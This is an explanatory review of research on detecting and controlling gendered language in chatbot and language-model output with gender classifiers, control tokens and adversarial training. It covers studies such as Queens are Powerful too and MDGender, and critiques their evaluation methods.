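# Controlling gendered language in generated text with trained gender classifiers

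## What gendered language is and how a classifier can control it

Gendered language is wording that signals a gender. Words such as "she", "king" and "waitress" do this explicitly, while other wording does it only by association, as when a story full of roaring engines leads most readers to picture a man. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation, pick up both kinds from the human writing they train on and reproduce them. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to control this with gender classifiers, programs that score how masculine, feminine or neutral a text is. Depending on the experiment, the goal was to make the generated text less gendered, make it more gendered, or change which gender it signals.

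### How a model writes, and where a classifier can act

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, give the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

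P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Given the opening "The nurse said that", the model might assign 60% probability to "she", 25% to "he" and 15% to "they" (the figures are invented). If the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about six in ten continuations will make the nurse a woman, though the opening doesn't specify the nurse's gender.

A classifier takes a text and outputs a probability for each label on a short fixed list. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) used the labels masculine, feminine and neutral. The user then either picks the most likely label or sets a threshold, for example flagging only texts that score above 0.7 for masculine. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more texts that should be flagged.

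Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the right label. It is only meaningful when compared with the score from guessing, which is 50% with two equally common labels and 33% with three. Accuracy can also mislead when one label is much more common than the others. More than 80% of the Wikipedia examples that Dinan and colleagues used were masculine, so a program that always answered "masculine" would score above 80%. They therefore calculated accuracy separately for each label and averaged the results.

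Such a score can enter the production of text at five places:

1. Before training, developers can use it to choose texts, for instance by dropping the most strongly masculine ones.
2. They can instead keep every text and attach the classifier's label to it. The model then learns which wording goes with which label, and a user can later ask for a label (a "control token").
3. During generation, the score can raise or lower the probability of each candidate for the next token.
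4. Once a text is finished, the program can discard it, pick a better-scoring draft, or send it for rewriting.
5. Developers can alter the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers, along a direction that tracks gender.

Changing the next token rests on Bayes' rule. The probability of a token given the desired label is proportional to the model's own probability for that token, multiplied by the probability of the label once the token is in place. Here is the nurse again, with invented classifier scores for "neutral":

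| Next token | Model's probability | Classifier's "neutral" score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 60% | 0.10 | 0.060 | 27% |
| he | 25% | 0.10 | 0.025 | 11% |
| they | 15% | 0.90 | 0.135 | 61% |

The classifier moves "they" from last place to first without retraining the model, which is the main attraction of working at generation time. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) points out that training a model toward an attribute takes a lot of data and a costly new run for each attribute, and can damage fluency and variety.

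Changing a model's internal activity also avoids retraining, but the original gender can remain in the internal state even when the output changes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) includes a test of activation addition on Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta. This method adds a fixed direction to the model's internal state, and it made words of the requested gender the more likely ones in 92.6% of cases. However, a newly trained probe (a small classifier that reads internal activity instead of words) could still recover the original gender from the altered state 99.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the intervention.

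### Explicit and statistical marking

Consider three sentences:

- The queen signed her name.
- I just got back from football practice.
- I regularly clean and cook dinner.

The sentence about the queen marks gender explicitly, with "queen" and "her". The football sentence comes from Dinan and colleagues' instructions for annotators. Many people would guess that a man said it, although women play and coach football too. This is called statistical marking, where the wording names no gender but occurs more often with one gender than another.

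The sentence about cooking has no gendered word either. It comes from the description of a character called "girl" in a collection of fantasy-game dialogues that Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) examined in *Queens are Powerful too*. A program that counts gendered words would classify it as neutral, but it is stereotyped because the writer chose housework to describe a girl.

In their 2020 work, Dinan and colleagues measured statistical marking by dividing each word's frequency in Wikipedia biographies of one gender by its overall frequency. "Finance" and "presiding" ranked near the top for men, and "cooking" and "kissing" for women. A word can be statistically associated with a gender without reflecting a stereotype about people. The women's list also includes "steamed", "towed" and "aground", presumably because English writers call ships "she".

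Only part of a text's gender comes from such words. The same researchers trained a classifier on the full Wikipedia texts, and its average accuracy over the three labels was 81.82%. Accuracy fell to 78.63% with explicitly gendered words removed and to 73.28% with names removed as well, against 33% for guessing. If people wrote about men and women the same way apart from names and pronouns, it should have fallen to chance. Word lists are never complete, so a few explicit words probably slipped through, but they can hardly account for a gap of 40 points.

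Readers also notice gendered language. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, showed 25 people stories that ChatGPT had written in February 2024. One said of a story about a man, "If you remove pronouns and names, it's clearly about a man". But readers and classifiers may react to different things. Women writers use more pronouns on average, and a classifier can use that difference. Strengers, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Adhering, Steering, and Queering*, doubt that a human reader would connect frequent pronouns with a woman.

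### Counting by hand

The simplest measurements use only explicit words. Dinan and colleagues counted the words in a text that appear on a fixed list of masculine and feminine words, and reported two figures: gendered words as a percentage of all words, and masculine words as a percentage of the gendered ones (the masculine share). Here is an invented passage of 40 words:

> The king cleaned his sword while the guards argued about the price of grain. A messenger came in, wet from the road, and gave him a letter. The queen read it aloud, and the king ordered everyone to the walls.

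The gendered words are "king", "his", "him", "queen" and "king". That makes 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. Four of the five are masculine, so the masculine share is 80%.

Gendered words make up a much smaller share of real dialogue. In the fantasy-game collection, LIGHT, they made up 0.94% of all words, and 73.4% of them were masculine. In ConvAI2, a collection of everyday small talk, they were more common (1.28%) and almost evenly split (50.05% masculine). So the two figures can vary independently, and neither measures what anyone in the text is doing. Both would stay the same if the queen "swept the floor" instead of "read it aloud".

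### Fewer, balanced, or the same for everyone

Papers on gender bias tend to describe their goal as "reducing" it, which can mean at least three different things. Achieving one may mean failing at another.

To reduce gendered words, an editor could change the king and queen to "rulers" and drop the pronouns, which brings the percentage of gendered words to zero. The masculine share is then undefined, because there are no gendered words to divide by. If the goal is balance, the editor could instead add "Her sister shut the gate behind her", which has three feminine words. The masculine share falls to 50%, but the percentage of gendered words rises from 12.5% to 17% (8 of 47).

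Treating people alike regardless of gender is a separate goal, because it concerns how the output changes when the person changes. *Hi, my name is Martha* (Smith and Williams, 2021) defines bias as any measurable difference in wording that depends on the gender or ethnicity associated with a conversation partner's name. When a speaker introduced herself to the chatbot with a woman's name, words such as "fashion" and "romance" appeared more often in the conversation, while "finance" and "poker" appeared more often with a man's name, though none of these words is explicitly gendered. Smith and Williams measured the difference by having a classifier predict the speaker's gender from the conversation, then subtracting the 50% accuracy expected by chance from the classifier's accuracy.

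A chatbot that told every user the story of the king in the same words would pass this test because it would treat them all alike. It would still do badly on the word counts, with a masculine share of 80%.

### The dispute over the aim

Strengers and colleagues think gender differences in text should often remain. They distinguish three approaches. "Adhering" follows what they regard as current practice and removes signs of gender, for example by changing "my wife" to "my partner". "Steering" amplifies gender against the prevailing norm. For example, an employer with too few women could write a job advertisement in a deliberately feminine style. "Queering" challenges the gender categories themselves, as when a chatbot presents itself as a device to which gender does not apply.

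Strengers and colleagues' best example against removal is an invented headline, "Men need to do more to help around the home", which implies that housework is women's job and men only help. In the neutral version, everyone should do their bit, which loses the finding that men do less housework. In a steered version, men should do their equal share. Strengers and colleagues reject removal outright for this headline, but think it may make applicants of all genders feel welcome in job advertisements. Their work is speculative design, and they did not test any of it on readers.

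They also raise the technical objection that a classifier used for steering cannot measure how strongly gendered a text is. Dinan and colleagues did use the classifier's probability in roughly that way, as a "masculine genderedness score" for biographies. But the objection has some force, because the probability measures confidence in a label, and a single "his" may justify as much confidence as a page of stereotypically masculine language.

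Identical treatment also has critics. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume a fair model ignores group differences. When prompted to be unbiased, some models changed correct answers to incorrect ones. For example, a model that had correctly identified an occupation in which women are overrepresented then said they were not.

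In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that models overlook relevant group differences more because they take a shortcut than because they can't recognize them. They had ten models decide whether a group difference mattered in each case before answering. This method outperformed four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. Both papers used multiple-choice questions about several kinds of social group, so their results apply only indirectly to gendered wording in free text.

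The most serious worry about neutral text is that it erases people who want their gender acknowledged. Smith and Williams concede this in a footnote. They aim for a chatbot that assumes nothing from a name, but would ideally let users choose. Benchmarks differ in how they treat neutral wording. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, count it as misgendering when the system has access to the person's gendered pronouns. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, allow neutral pronouns throughout because nobody in their texts has a stated preference.

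Nine of the people Gaba and colleagues interviewed were non-binary or transgender, and they disagreed about the stories ChatGPT wrote about an unspecified "person". Some liked the absence of assumptions, while three took offence at the lack of diversity. But the stories were not very neutral, since ChatGPT had used "she" in 22 of 40 and "he" in 15.

Neutral words may not produce a neutral picture in the reader's mind. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, timed French speakers as they judged whether a sentence beginning with "il" (he) or "elle" (she) could follow one with an unmarked noun such as "l'élève" (the pupil). The responses still showed a masculine bias, while forms that spell out both genders, such as "un·e enfant" (a child), gave more balanced results. Other French and German studies found no difference between neutral wording and naming both genders,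 so the question is far from settled, and the result may not carry over to English. According to *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, languages with gendered nouns have mostly tried to make women visible, while languages that mark gender only in pronouns have more often removed the marking.

Much of the research cannot detect erasure because it treats gender as binary. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) cites a survey of 176 papers on gender bias in language technology, over 93% of which did so. Adding a third label, "neutral", is of limited help. In Dinan and colleagues' scheme, it covers both characters with a non-binary identity and things that have no gender by definition, such as a magic tree. A generator that follows this label therefore scores the same whether it writes about a non-binary person or leaves gender out.

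## A fantasy-game chatbot controlled by counting gendered words

*Queens are Powerful too*, a 2019 study by Dinan and colleagues at Facebook, was the first to apply control tokens to gender bias, with the aim of making a chatbot's replies less gendered. Researchers had already used such labels for other properties of text. Dinan and colleagues based their labels on a list of gendered words, which is the simplest form of the method. Later work replaced the list with a trained classifier.

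### An unbalanced game

The chatbot was trained on the LIGHT dialogues, in which pairs of online workers played the game's characters, each using a short self-description called a persona. Annotators found 258 male characters and 159 female ones, with no stated gender for the other 1,460. The personas mentioned men nearly three times as often as women, which fits the dialogues' masculine share of 73.4%.

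Three annotators also checked the personas for offensive content and flagged just over 2%, which the team removed. But they let through a farmer's wife whose husband "only seems to stay with me out of duty", and a wife who spends her days washing and cleaning. Dinan and colleagues found sexism very hard to define, let alone measure at scale. Their labels controlled only whether a reply contains gendered words, a much narrower property.

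### How the four labels work

1. Before training, a program compares every reply in the data with lists of gendered words. It records whether the reply has at least one feminine word and whether it has at least one masculine word.
2. This puts the reply in one of four bins: neutral (no gendered words), masculine-only, feminine-only or mixed.
3. The program adds the bin's label to the end of the conversation so far. The model then trains to produce the reply from the conversation and the label together.
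4. When someone uses the chatbot, there is no reply to check yet, so the developer chooses the label.

Suppose a guard asks who lives in the tower, and the human player answers, "The queen and her daughters." This reply goes in the feminine-only bin, and the model gets that label as input before predicting the reply. It therefore learns P(reply | conversation, bin) instead of an ordinary chatbot's P(reply | conversation). Because the label is always correct in training, the model learns to make "queen" more likely and "king" much less likely after "feminine-only".

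The label is only a learned association, so the model can still produce a word that doesn't fit. The label also doesn't specify how many gendered words to use, where to put them or how to describe anyone.

In the test data, 60.65% of the human replies were neutral, 27.21% masculine-only, 7.61% feminine-only and 4.63% mixed. If the training data had the same proportions, it contained between three and four masculine-only replies for every feminine-only one.

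### The other two remedies

Dinan and colleagues compared the labels with two changes to the training data. One copied every dialogue containing a gendered word and swapped each gendered word in the copy for its counterpart, so that "grandmother" became "grandfather". This takes little work, but it can produce ungrammatical sentences and only covers words on the list.

The other was to pay people to write new material. Workers rewrote existing personas for the opposite gender, then invented new ones. The instructions called for strong and diverse characters, such as a woman who explores unknown lands, but the workers created three times as many male characters as female ones, and the team discarded the new male ones. That left 2,629 additional personas. Other workers used these to write 507 dialogues, about 6% of the size of the original data.

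The team trained one model with no remedy, one with each remedy alone and one with all three. All started from the same small model, already trained on Reddit conversations. The last column below shows the F1 score, which measures how many words the chatbot's reply shares with the human one (higher is better).

| Training | Gendered words where the human reply had none | Masculine share where the human reply had only feminine words | Overlap with human replies |
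|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2.37% | 77.99% | 11.42 |
| Swapped words | 0.88% | 56.18% | 11.62 |
| New dialogues | 2.76% | 72.10% | 10.44 |
| Labels | 0.14% | 2.69% | 11.38 |
| All three | 0.14% | 7.13% | 11.99 |

Without a remedy, about 78% of the model's gendered words were masculine even where the human used only feminine ones. One reply was "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom." Dinan and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the bias in its data. The results across all four bins support this, since the model's masculine share was above the 73.4% in LIGHT in every bin and around 90% in the two largest. The 78% alone would not quite establish it, because the model had no access to the feminine words the human was about to use.

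### The model had a hint

The comparison in this table is uneven in favour of the labels, which look far better than the other remedies. For each test conversation, Dinan and colleagues gave the labelled models the bin of the true human reply. The other models didn't have this information about the answer, and nobody has it in a live conversation.

The 2.69% therefore shows only that the model follows the label closely when someone supplies the right one. The model might not use feminine words in the right places by itself. Even with the hint, the labels-only model's overlap score was no better than that of the model without any remedy.

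Dinan and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they took the model with all three remedies and fixed one label for the whole test, whatever the human had written. With the neutral label, gendered words stayed between 0.14% and 0.24% in every bin, so the control works without the hint. Overlap with the human replies fell only from 11.99 to 11.61, presumably because neutral was the right label for 61% of the replies anyway. Overlap fell to about 10.6 with either the masculine-only or the feminine-only label, and to 9.79 with the mixed label.

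The masculine-only label was more reliable than the feminine-only label. With the masculine-only label fixed, 2% to 4% of the gendered words were feminine, compared with 7% to 16% that were masculine when the feminine-only label was fixed. The shortage of feminine-only replies in the original data may be the reason, although the new dialogues were meant to offset it.

### Offence and human judgement

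Dinan and colleagues also ran an existing offensive-language classifier on the replies. It flagged 14.25% of replies from the model with no remedy, 10.37% from the model with all three remedies, and 13.0% of human replies. This fits the idea that gendered and offensive language tend to occur together, but a classifier trained to catch insults is little help in detecting stereotyped personas, such as one whose whole life is housework.

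For the human evaluation, the team collected 100 conversations between people and the models, with the neutral label fixed. Other people then compared pairs of conversations. They found it harder to guess the speaker's gender from the controlled model's replies (p < 0.01) and found its conversations just as engaging. Engagement could have dropped if the model had simply replaced words like "witch" with dull ones like "person".

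The evaluators guessed the speaker's gender because direct questions about sexism or gender bias had worked less well. The result is therefore direct evidence that the replies were less gendered, but only indirect evidence that they were less biased. The word lists also lacked "hag" and "wench", both common in LIGHT, so a reply containing either word could still count as neutral.

### A reproduction with a different baseline

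Eaton and Naghavi (2022), in *[Re] Reproduction and Extension of "Queens are Powerful too"*, repeated the experiment on a single graphics processor, and each model took at most five hours to train. The control still worked well. The model with all three remedies had a masculine share of 1.95% when the human reply had only feminine words and 97.13% when it had only masculine words. These tests again used the true reply's bin.

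Eaton and Naghavi did not reproduce the amplification. In the feminine-only bin, 42% of their baseline's gendered words were masculine, against 78% in the original study. In the neutral bin the figures were 45% and 88%, so their baseline used slightly more feminine words than masculine ones. They mention the difference but still describe the main trends as the same. That description is fair for the labels, but the two studies disagree on whether an untreated model exaggerates the bias in its data.

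They suggest this may be because they stopped training at a different point or because the original team counted with a shorter list of words. Their baseline produced more than twice as many gendered words where the human reply had none (5.48% against 2.37%), which would fit the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the measured bias of the same kind of model depends heavily on which words are on the list.

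Eaton and Naghavi also tested whether the new dialogues were worth paying for. Without them, the overlap score fell from 15.56 to 15.31, and the gender measures changed by at most about two percentage points. They conclude that swapped words and labels may be enough.

### The same labels in BlenderBot

Facebook researchers Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BlenderBot, a much larger chatbot for everyday conversation, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. They continued training the version with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using the same four labels. They then fixed one label at a time and counted how many replies contained a gendered word. The table gives their results on ConvAI2, the collection of small talk. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts what people wrote, so lower is better.

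| Model and label | Replies with a masculine word | Replies with a feminine word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 4.3% | 4.1% | 8.8 |
| Neutral | 0.8% | 1.6% | 9.7 |
| Masculine-only | 65.5% | 2.9% | 9.9 |
| Feminine-only | 2.15% | 68.4% | 9.9 |
| Mixed | 49.4% | 57.1% | 10.3 |

The neutral label worked, but prediction got somewhat worse. People who compared the neutral version with the original were split exactly 50 to 50 on which they would rather talk to. A safety classifier flagged 5.3% of the neutral version's replies to Reddit conversations, down from 10.0% for the original.

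Another of Xu and colleagues' tests suggests that the missing gendered words don't explain that drop. When they blocked the words on a gender word list during generation, without any labels, the flagged share only fell to 9.4%. More likely, the neutral label also steers the model towards milder replies, because neutral replies in the training data are milder. In a Cambridge master's thesis, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation*, Lau (2021) checked the four collections of conversations used to fine-tune BlenderBot with automatic filters, which flagged 3.9% of the neutral replies as offensive, 6.6% of the masculine-only ones and 8.0% of the feminine-only ones.

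The improvement disappeared when people tried to provoke the chatbot. In 180 such conversations, judges found 55.0% of the original model's replies acceptable and 55.6% of the neutral version's, a difference of one reply. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be the wrong test for a method aimed at gender bias. They still recommend the labels, since the conversations were no less engaging, but acknowledge that a fixed list of masculine and feminine words is a serious limitation.

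### Adding labels for stereotypes

Lau repeated the BlenderBot experiment on a version with 90 million parameters and got similar results. With the neutral label, replies containing a masculine word fell from 7.9% to 1.4%, and replies containing a feminine word from 5.25% to 2.1%. But the retrained model did about as well with no label (1.6% and 1.8%), probably because it had learned to use gendered words only after a label that called for them. After training, a developer may therefore need to set the label only when they want gendered replies.

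Lau then tried to control stereotypes as well. The extra training data came from StereoSet, which gives each opening sentence three possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is unrelated. For "The schoolgirl was standing outside", the stereotyped continuation has the girl wearing a skirt, and the one that goes against the stereotype describes her as "bulky and muscular". Combining these three categories with the four bins gives twelve labels.

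Lau measured the effect by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the two related continuations. The score is the percentage of examples where the stereotyped continuation was more probable, minus the percentage where the other was. Zero would mean no overall preference. On the gender examples, the model with four labels scored −33%, so it already leaned against the stereotypes, and the model with twelve scored −31%. With only 60 examples, reversing the preference on one changes the score by more than three points, so the difference is no evidence of an improvement.

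With the label for neutral and unrelated text, the twelve-label model used no gendered words in its replies to 425 StereoSet openings, and the filters flagged none of the replies as offensive. The word counts did not measure whether the model still preferred one kind of continuation to the other.

The result is unclear partly because most of StereoSet's examples are about race, religion or profession instead of gender, and some make little sense. In one, the opening is about a Ukrainian woman, but both related continuations are about a man.

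### Keeping "queen" and removing the insult

Word counts also have the opposite problem, because a neutral label removes the word "queen" along with any stereotype about queens. The feminine-only label brings the word back, but someone has to know when to choose it, and it doesn't affect what the reply says about the queen.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue that a good chatbot should keep reasonable signs of gender and lose only the prejudiced ones. They object that methods such as word swapping push a model towards giving everyone the same reply, which reduces variety and can produce nonsense such as "he gave birth to a baby". They class "actress" as an unbiased gender feature, and "jealous" as a biased one if the chatbot says it about a woman but not about a man in the same situation.

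No word list can separate fair language from prejudiced language, because the same word may be either, depending on where it appears. Liu and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to do it, in two stages.

The first stage needs examples of gendered but acceptable language. Liu and colleagues took Twitter and Reddit messages that had words of only one gender, then removed any that were offensive, were strongly positive or negative, or mentioned careers or family. This left 288,255 messages from Twitter and 57,598 from Reddit.

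They used these to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a message into a list of numbers and then reconstructs the message from it. Here the list has two parts, 200 numbers for gender and 800 for everything else. One classifier guesses the message's gender from the gender part, and the autoencoder is rewarded when the guess is right. A second classifier guesses from the rest, and here the training is adversarial: the classifier keeps learning to guess better, while the autoencoder learns to leave it nothing to go on. If p is the probability that the second classifier gives to "male", its uncertainty is the entropy

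H = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

which is highest at p = 0.5, a coin toss. The autoencoder should therefore make H as large as possible. (Liu and colleagues write that they minimize it, which would make the classifier more certain. As their stated aim is an even split, this is presumably a slip.) Two more classifiers work in the same way to keep the ordinary content of the message out of the gender part.

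In the second stage, the autoencoder separates the chatbot's replies into a gender part and the rest, and two new classifiers, one for each part, predict whether the conversation is about a man or a woman. Training favours replies where the classifier for the gender part is right and the one for the rest is wrong. If the chatbot keeps calling women jealous, "jealous" should end up in the rest, because the autoencoder never learned to treat it as an acceptable sign of gender. The second classifier can then use the word to identify women, so training penalises the chatbot for it. Training doesn't penalise "actress" in this way, because that word belongs in the gender part.

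The separation was good but incomplete. On Twitter messages, a newly trained classifier recognized the gender from the gender part 97% of the time and from the rest 68% of the time. On Reddit, the second figure was 60%. If the two genders were equally common, 68% is 18 points better than guessing, though Liu and colleagues call it only slightly better.

The test of the chatbot used 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in their gendered words. The table shows the results for Twitter. The third method pulls together the model's internal representations of paired words such as "he" and "she". The last column measures variety as the share of two-word sequences that were distinct.

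| Training | Offensive replies, messages about men | Offensive replies, messages about women | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 22.3% | 2.90% |
| Swapped words | 30.8% | 32.1% | 1.28% |
| Paired words pulled together | 24.1% | 24.1% | 1.91% |
| Adversarial | 12.8% | 13.3% | 3.46% |

Pulling the paired words together gave almost perfect equality, but only because the chatbot answered nearly every pair of messages identically. It also became more offensive to both genders. The adversarial version came close to equality and was less offensive and more varied than the original. Of the five measures on Twitter, only positive sentiment still differed significantly, in favour of men.

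This equality came partly from nearly dropping some subjects. The original chatbot used family words almost five times as often in replies about women as in replies about men. Afterwards the rates were about the same, but they had fallen by 97% for women and 89% for men. Career words also nearly disappeared, although most remained on Reddit. Training continued until the chatbot passed a fairness test built in the same way as the final one, so a good result on the final test is less surprising.

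The method also depends on its first filter, which counts a message that mentions family as possibly biased but can pass one about a woman's looks. When a message said that a poor boy was sick, the adversarial chatbot replied that he was "a very handsome man", and for a sick girl it twice called her "a beautiful woman". Liu and colleagues present these replies as a success, treating "handsome" and "beautiful" as legitimate signs of gender. Many readers would call this a stereotype, and both replies are strange things to say about a sick child. Liu and colleagues had no human judges rate the replies and did not compare their chatbot with one that uses the four labels.

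## A classifier for the person spoken about, spoken to and speaking

A word list can detect a gendered word, but not whose gender it signals. In "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", the masculine name belongs to the listener and the feminine one to the speaker. A list that included names would label this greeting "mixed", as it would any story about a king and a queen. Dinan and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a classifier that gives separate labels for the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. For the greeting, it should label the listener masculine and the speaker feminine.

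The division follows linguistics research, which has found that people describe men and women with different adjectives and verbs and adjust what they say to their audience. For example, a man might discuss hairstyling differently with another man than with a woman. The division could also let a developer keep a chatbot's personality unchanged while making it speak to and about everyone in a similar way.

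A classifier can also use context. For example, "bag" is an insult for a woman only in a phrase like "old bag", and "cup" suggests a man only in a phrase like "wear a cup".

### Where the labels came from

Dinan and colleagues took their training texts from eight existing datasets and worked out most of the gender labels automatically. The table shows how many examples have each label.

| Dataset | Whose gender | Source of the label | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Unknown |
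|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | Person spoken about | Count of "he", "she" and "they" on the page | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million | – |
| Funpedia (informal versions of Wikipedia sentences) | Person spoken about | Similar to Wikipedia | 19,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations about an article) | Person spoken about | Subject of the article | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
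| ImageChat (conversations about an image) | Person spoken about | Captions from an image-captioning program | 39,000 | 15,000 | 154,000 | – |
| Yelp reviews | Speaker | Confident guesses by an older classifier | 1 million | 1 million | – | – |
| ConvAI2 | Speaker and listener | Annotators who read the personas | 22,000 | 22,000 | – | 86,000 |
| OpenSubtitles (film dialogue) | Speaker | Characters' names and words such as "daughter" | 149,000 | 69,000 | – | 131,000 |
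| OpenSubtitles (film dialogue) | Listener | Gender of the next character to speak | 95,000 | 45,000 | – | 209,000 |
| LIGHT | Speaker and listener | Annotators who read the personas | 13,000 | 8,000 | – | 83,000 |

These shortcuts produce mistakes. Every paragraph of a Wikipedia page gets the label of the whole page, so a paragraph about a woman's father counts as feminine. The dataset card for Dinan and colleagues' data shows a Wizard of Wikipedia message that only asks whether the other person knows anything about Krav Maga, a martial art. Its label is masculine, although it mentions no man.

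### Unknown genders and rare labels

None of the datasets had labels for all three roles. Wikipedia, for instance, doesn't give the gender of whoever wrote a page. Dinan and colleagues kept the incomplete examples and filled in the missing labels in two ways.

Where the gender of the person spoken about was missing, a classifier trained on the first four datasets in the table predicted it. The dataset card shows its predictions for a ConvAI2 speaker who is "getting ready to do some cheetah chasing to stay in shape". With only masculine and feminine as options, the classifier predicted masculine, with a score of 0.65. When neutral was also an option, it predicted neutral, with a score of 0.45. The sentence isn't about a third person, so the masculine prediction presumably reflects the sporty topic.

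If the gender of the speaker or listener was missing, the program chose masculine or feminine at random and kept switching the label between passes through the data. Suppose the classifier gives such a text the probability p for masculine. Over two passes with opposite labels, the average penalty in training is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. The classifier therefore learns to remain undecided when a text gives no clue.

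Some labels were also much rarer than others, so the team repeated examples with the rarer labels until all three were equally common in training.

### How the classifier scores a label

The classifier has the same design as BERT, a Google language model that converts text into lists of numbers. It converts the text into one list and each possible label into another. The score for a label is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

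P(label | text) = exp(score of the label) / sum of exp(score) over all the labels

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Say the greeting to John becomes (1, 2). With invented numbers for the labels, the result for the listener is:

| Label | Numbers | Dot product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 77% |
| Feminine | (−1.5, 1) | 0.5 | 17% |
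| Neutral | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 6% |

Training adjusts the model to give the correct label a higher probability. Because the labels are part of the input, one model can handle all three roles. To find the speaker's gender, the program scores the same text against the three labels for the speaker.

### Test sentences written to reveal gender

Because the training labels were noisy, Dinan and colleagues paid crowdworkers to produce a cleaner test set, MDGender. Pairs of workers received personas with a stated gender and chatted about part of a Wikipedia biography. Other workers then rewrote each message so that most people would guess a particular gender, man or woman, for the person spoken about, spoken to or speaking. They also rated whether a reader would be certain, pretty sure or unsure of the guess. The rating was meant to distinguish explicit gender markers from phrases that are only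 statistically associated with a gender, such as "football practice".

One worker changed "I am a Chef" to "i am a chef and nfl player" for a male speaker, and another changed "my kids" to "my son" for a message about a man. The final set has 2,345 sentences, split fairly evenly between the three roles and two genders.

Even these labels contain errors. One worker, asked to make the speaker a woman, added "How about you ma'am?", which marks the listener as a woman instead. The team's own example of a message about a man is "nice to meet you too, David!", but David is the listener. If such mix-ups are common, a perfect classifier would score well below 100% on this test.

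A more basic problem is that the workers were playing roles, and Dinan and colleagues note that people may perform a gender inauthentically or idiosyncratically when it isn't their own. According to the dataset card, 67% of the workers were men, 18% were women, 0.2% were non-binary and the rest preferred not to say. Unless the team matched workers with their own gender, men wrote most of the lines for female speakers, and the speaker part of the test measures whether the classifier recognizes how crowdworkers think women talk.

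### Accuracy, and how close it is to guessing

Dinan and colleagues trained one classifier for each role and a joint one for all three. MDGender has only masculine and feminine sentences, so guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier | Person spoken about | Listener | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person spoken about | 70.43% | 44.44% | 67.75% |
| Trained on the listener | 50.12% | 49.39% | 50.41% |
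| Trained on the speaker | 46.97% | 57.27% | 78.21% |
| Trained on all three | 62.59% | 78.25% | 72.15% |

The classifier trained only on the listener learned almost nothing. It labelled nearly every sentence masculine, whichever role the team tested. Joint training raised accuracy on the listener by 29 points, but the jointly trained classifier scored six to eight points lower on the other two roles than the specialized classifiers did.

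Dinan and colleagues cite the specialized classifiers' failure on other roles as evidence that gender shows up differently in each role, but the table only partly supports this. The listener classifier also failed on its own role, so its failure on the others isn't evidence of a difference between roles. The classifier trained on the person spoken about identified the speaker's gender almost as well as the joint classifier.

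The joint classifier's three scores average 71.00%, but the preprint gives an overall average of 67.13%. The dataset card, which cites the published version, repeats 67.13%. Each of the three scores is consistent with the masculine and feminine accuracies it is based on, so the mistake is probably in the overall average. Both averages are well above the best specialized classifier's 60.87%.

Accuracy was much lower on ordinary conversation, where guessing would again give 50%. On ConvAI2's small talk, the joint classifier was right about the speaker 54.83% of the time and about the listener 53.63% of the time. On film dialogue it scored 58.12% and 57.01%, and on LIGHT 58.65% and 60.20%.

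The gap arises because the MDGender workers were told to make gender obvious, while people making small talk were not. Most everyday sentences may give no clue to the speaker's gender, in which case no classifier could do much better. A gender label for the speaker or listener of such a sentence is then only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Dinan and colleagues nevertheless used such labels to steer a chatbot.

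The classifier scored higher on Yelp reviews (69.5%), but the reference labels there were another classifier's confident predictions, so the score measures agreement between the two classifiers on the easier cases.

### Nobody tested most of the neutral label

Making text less gendered requires a classifier that recognizes neutral text. MDGender has no neutral sentences, so it can't be used to test this. On the test portions of the training datasets, the joint classifier correctly labelled 81.82% of the neutral examples in Wizard of Wikipedia, 70.52% in Funpedia, 55.20% in Wikipedia and 33.22% in ImageChat, which is no better than guessing.

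Those figures cover only the person spoken about. The training data had no neutral examples for the speaker or the listener, so a sentence without any sign of gender should get roughly equal probabilities for masculine and feminine instead of a neutral label. A developer could treat an even split as a sign of neutral text, but conflicting clues could also produce one, for instance if an NFL player introduces herself as Tina.

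It's also unclear what "neutral" means in the Wikipedia data. The most characteristic words of the neutral pages include "volcanic", "tropical" and "electrified". The team tried to select only biographies with a program that used page titles, but it apparently let through many pages about places and machines. A classifier can learn to label a page about a volcano as neutral without learning to recognize neutral writing about a person.

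### Wikipedia without pronouns and names

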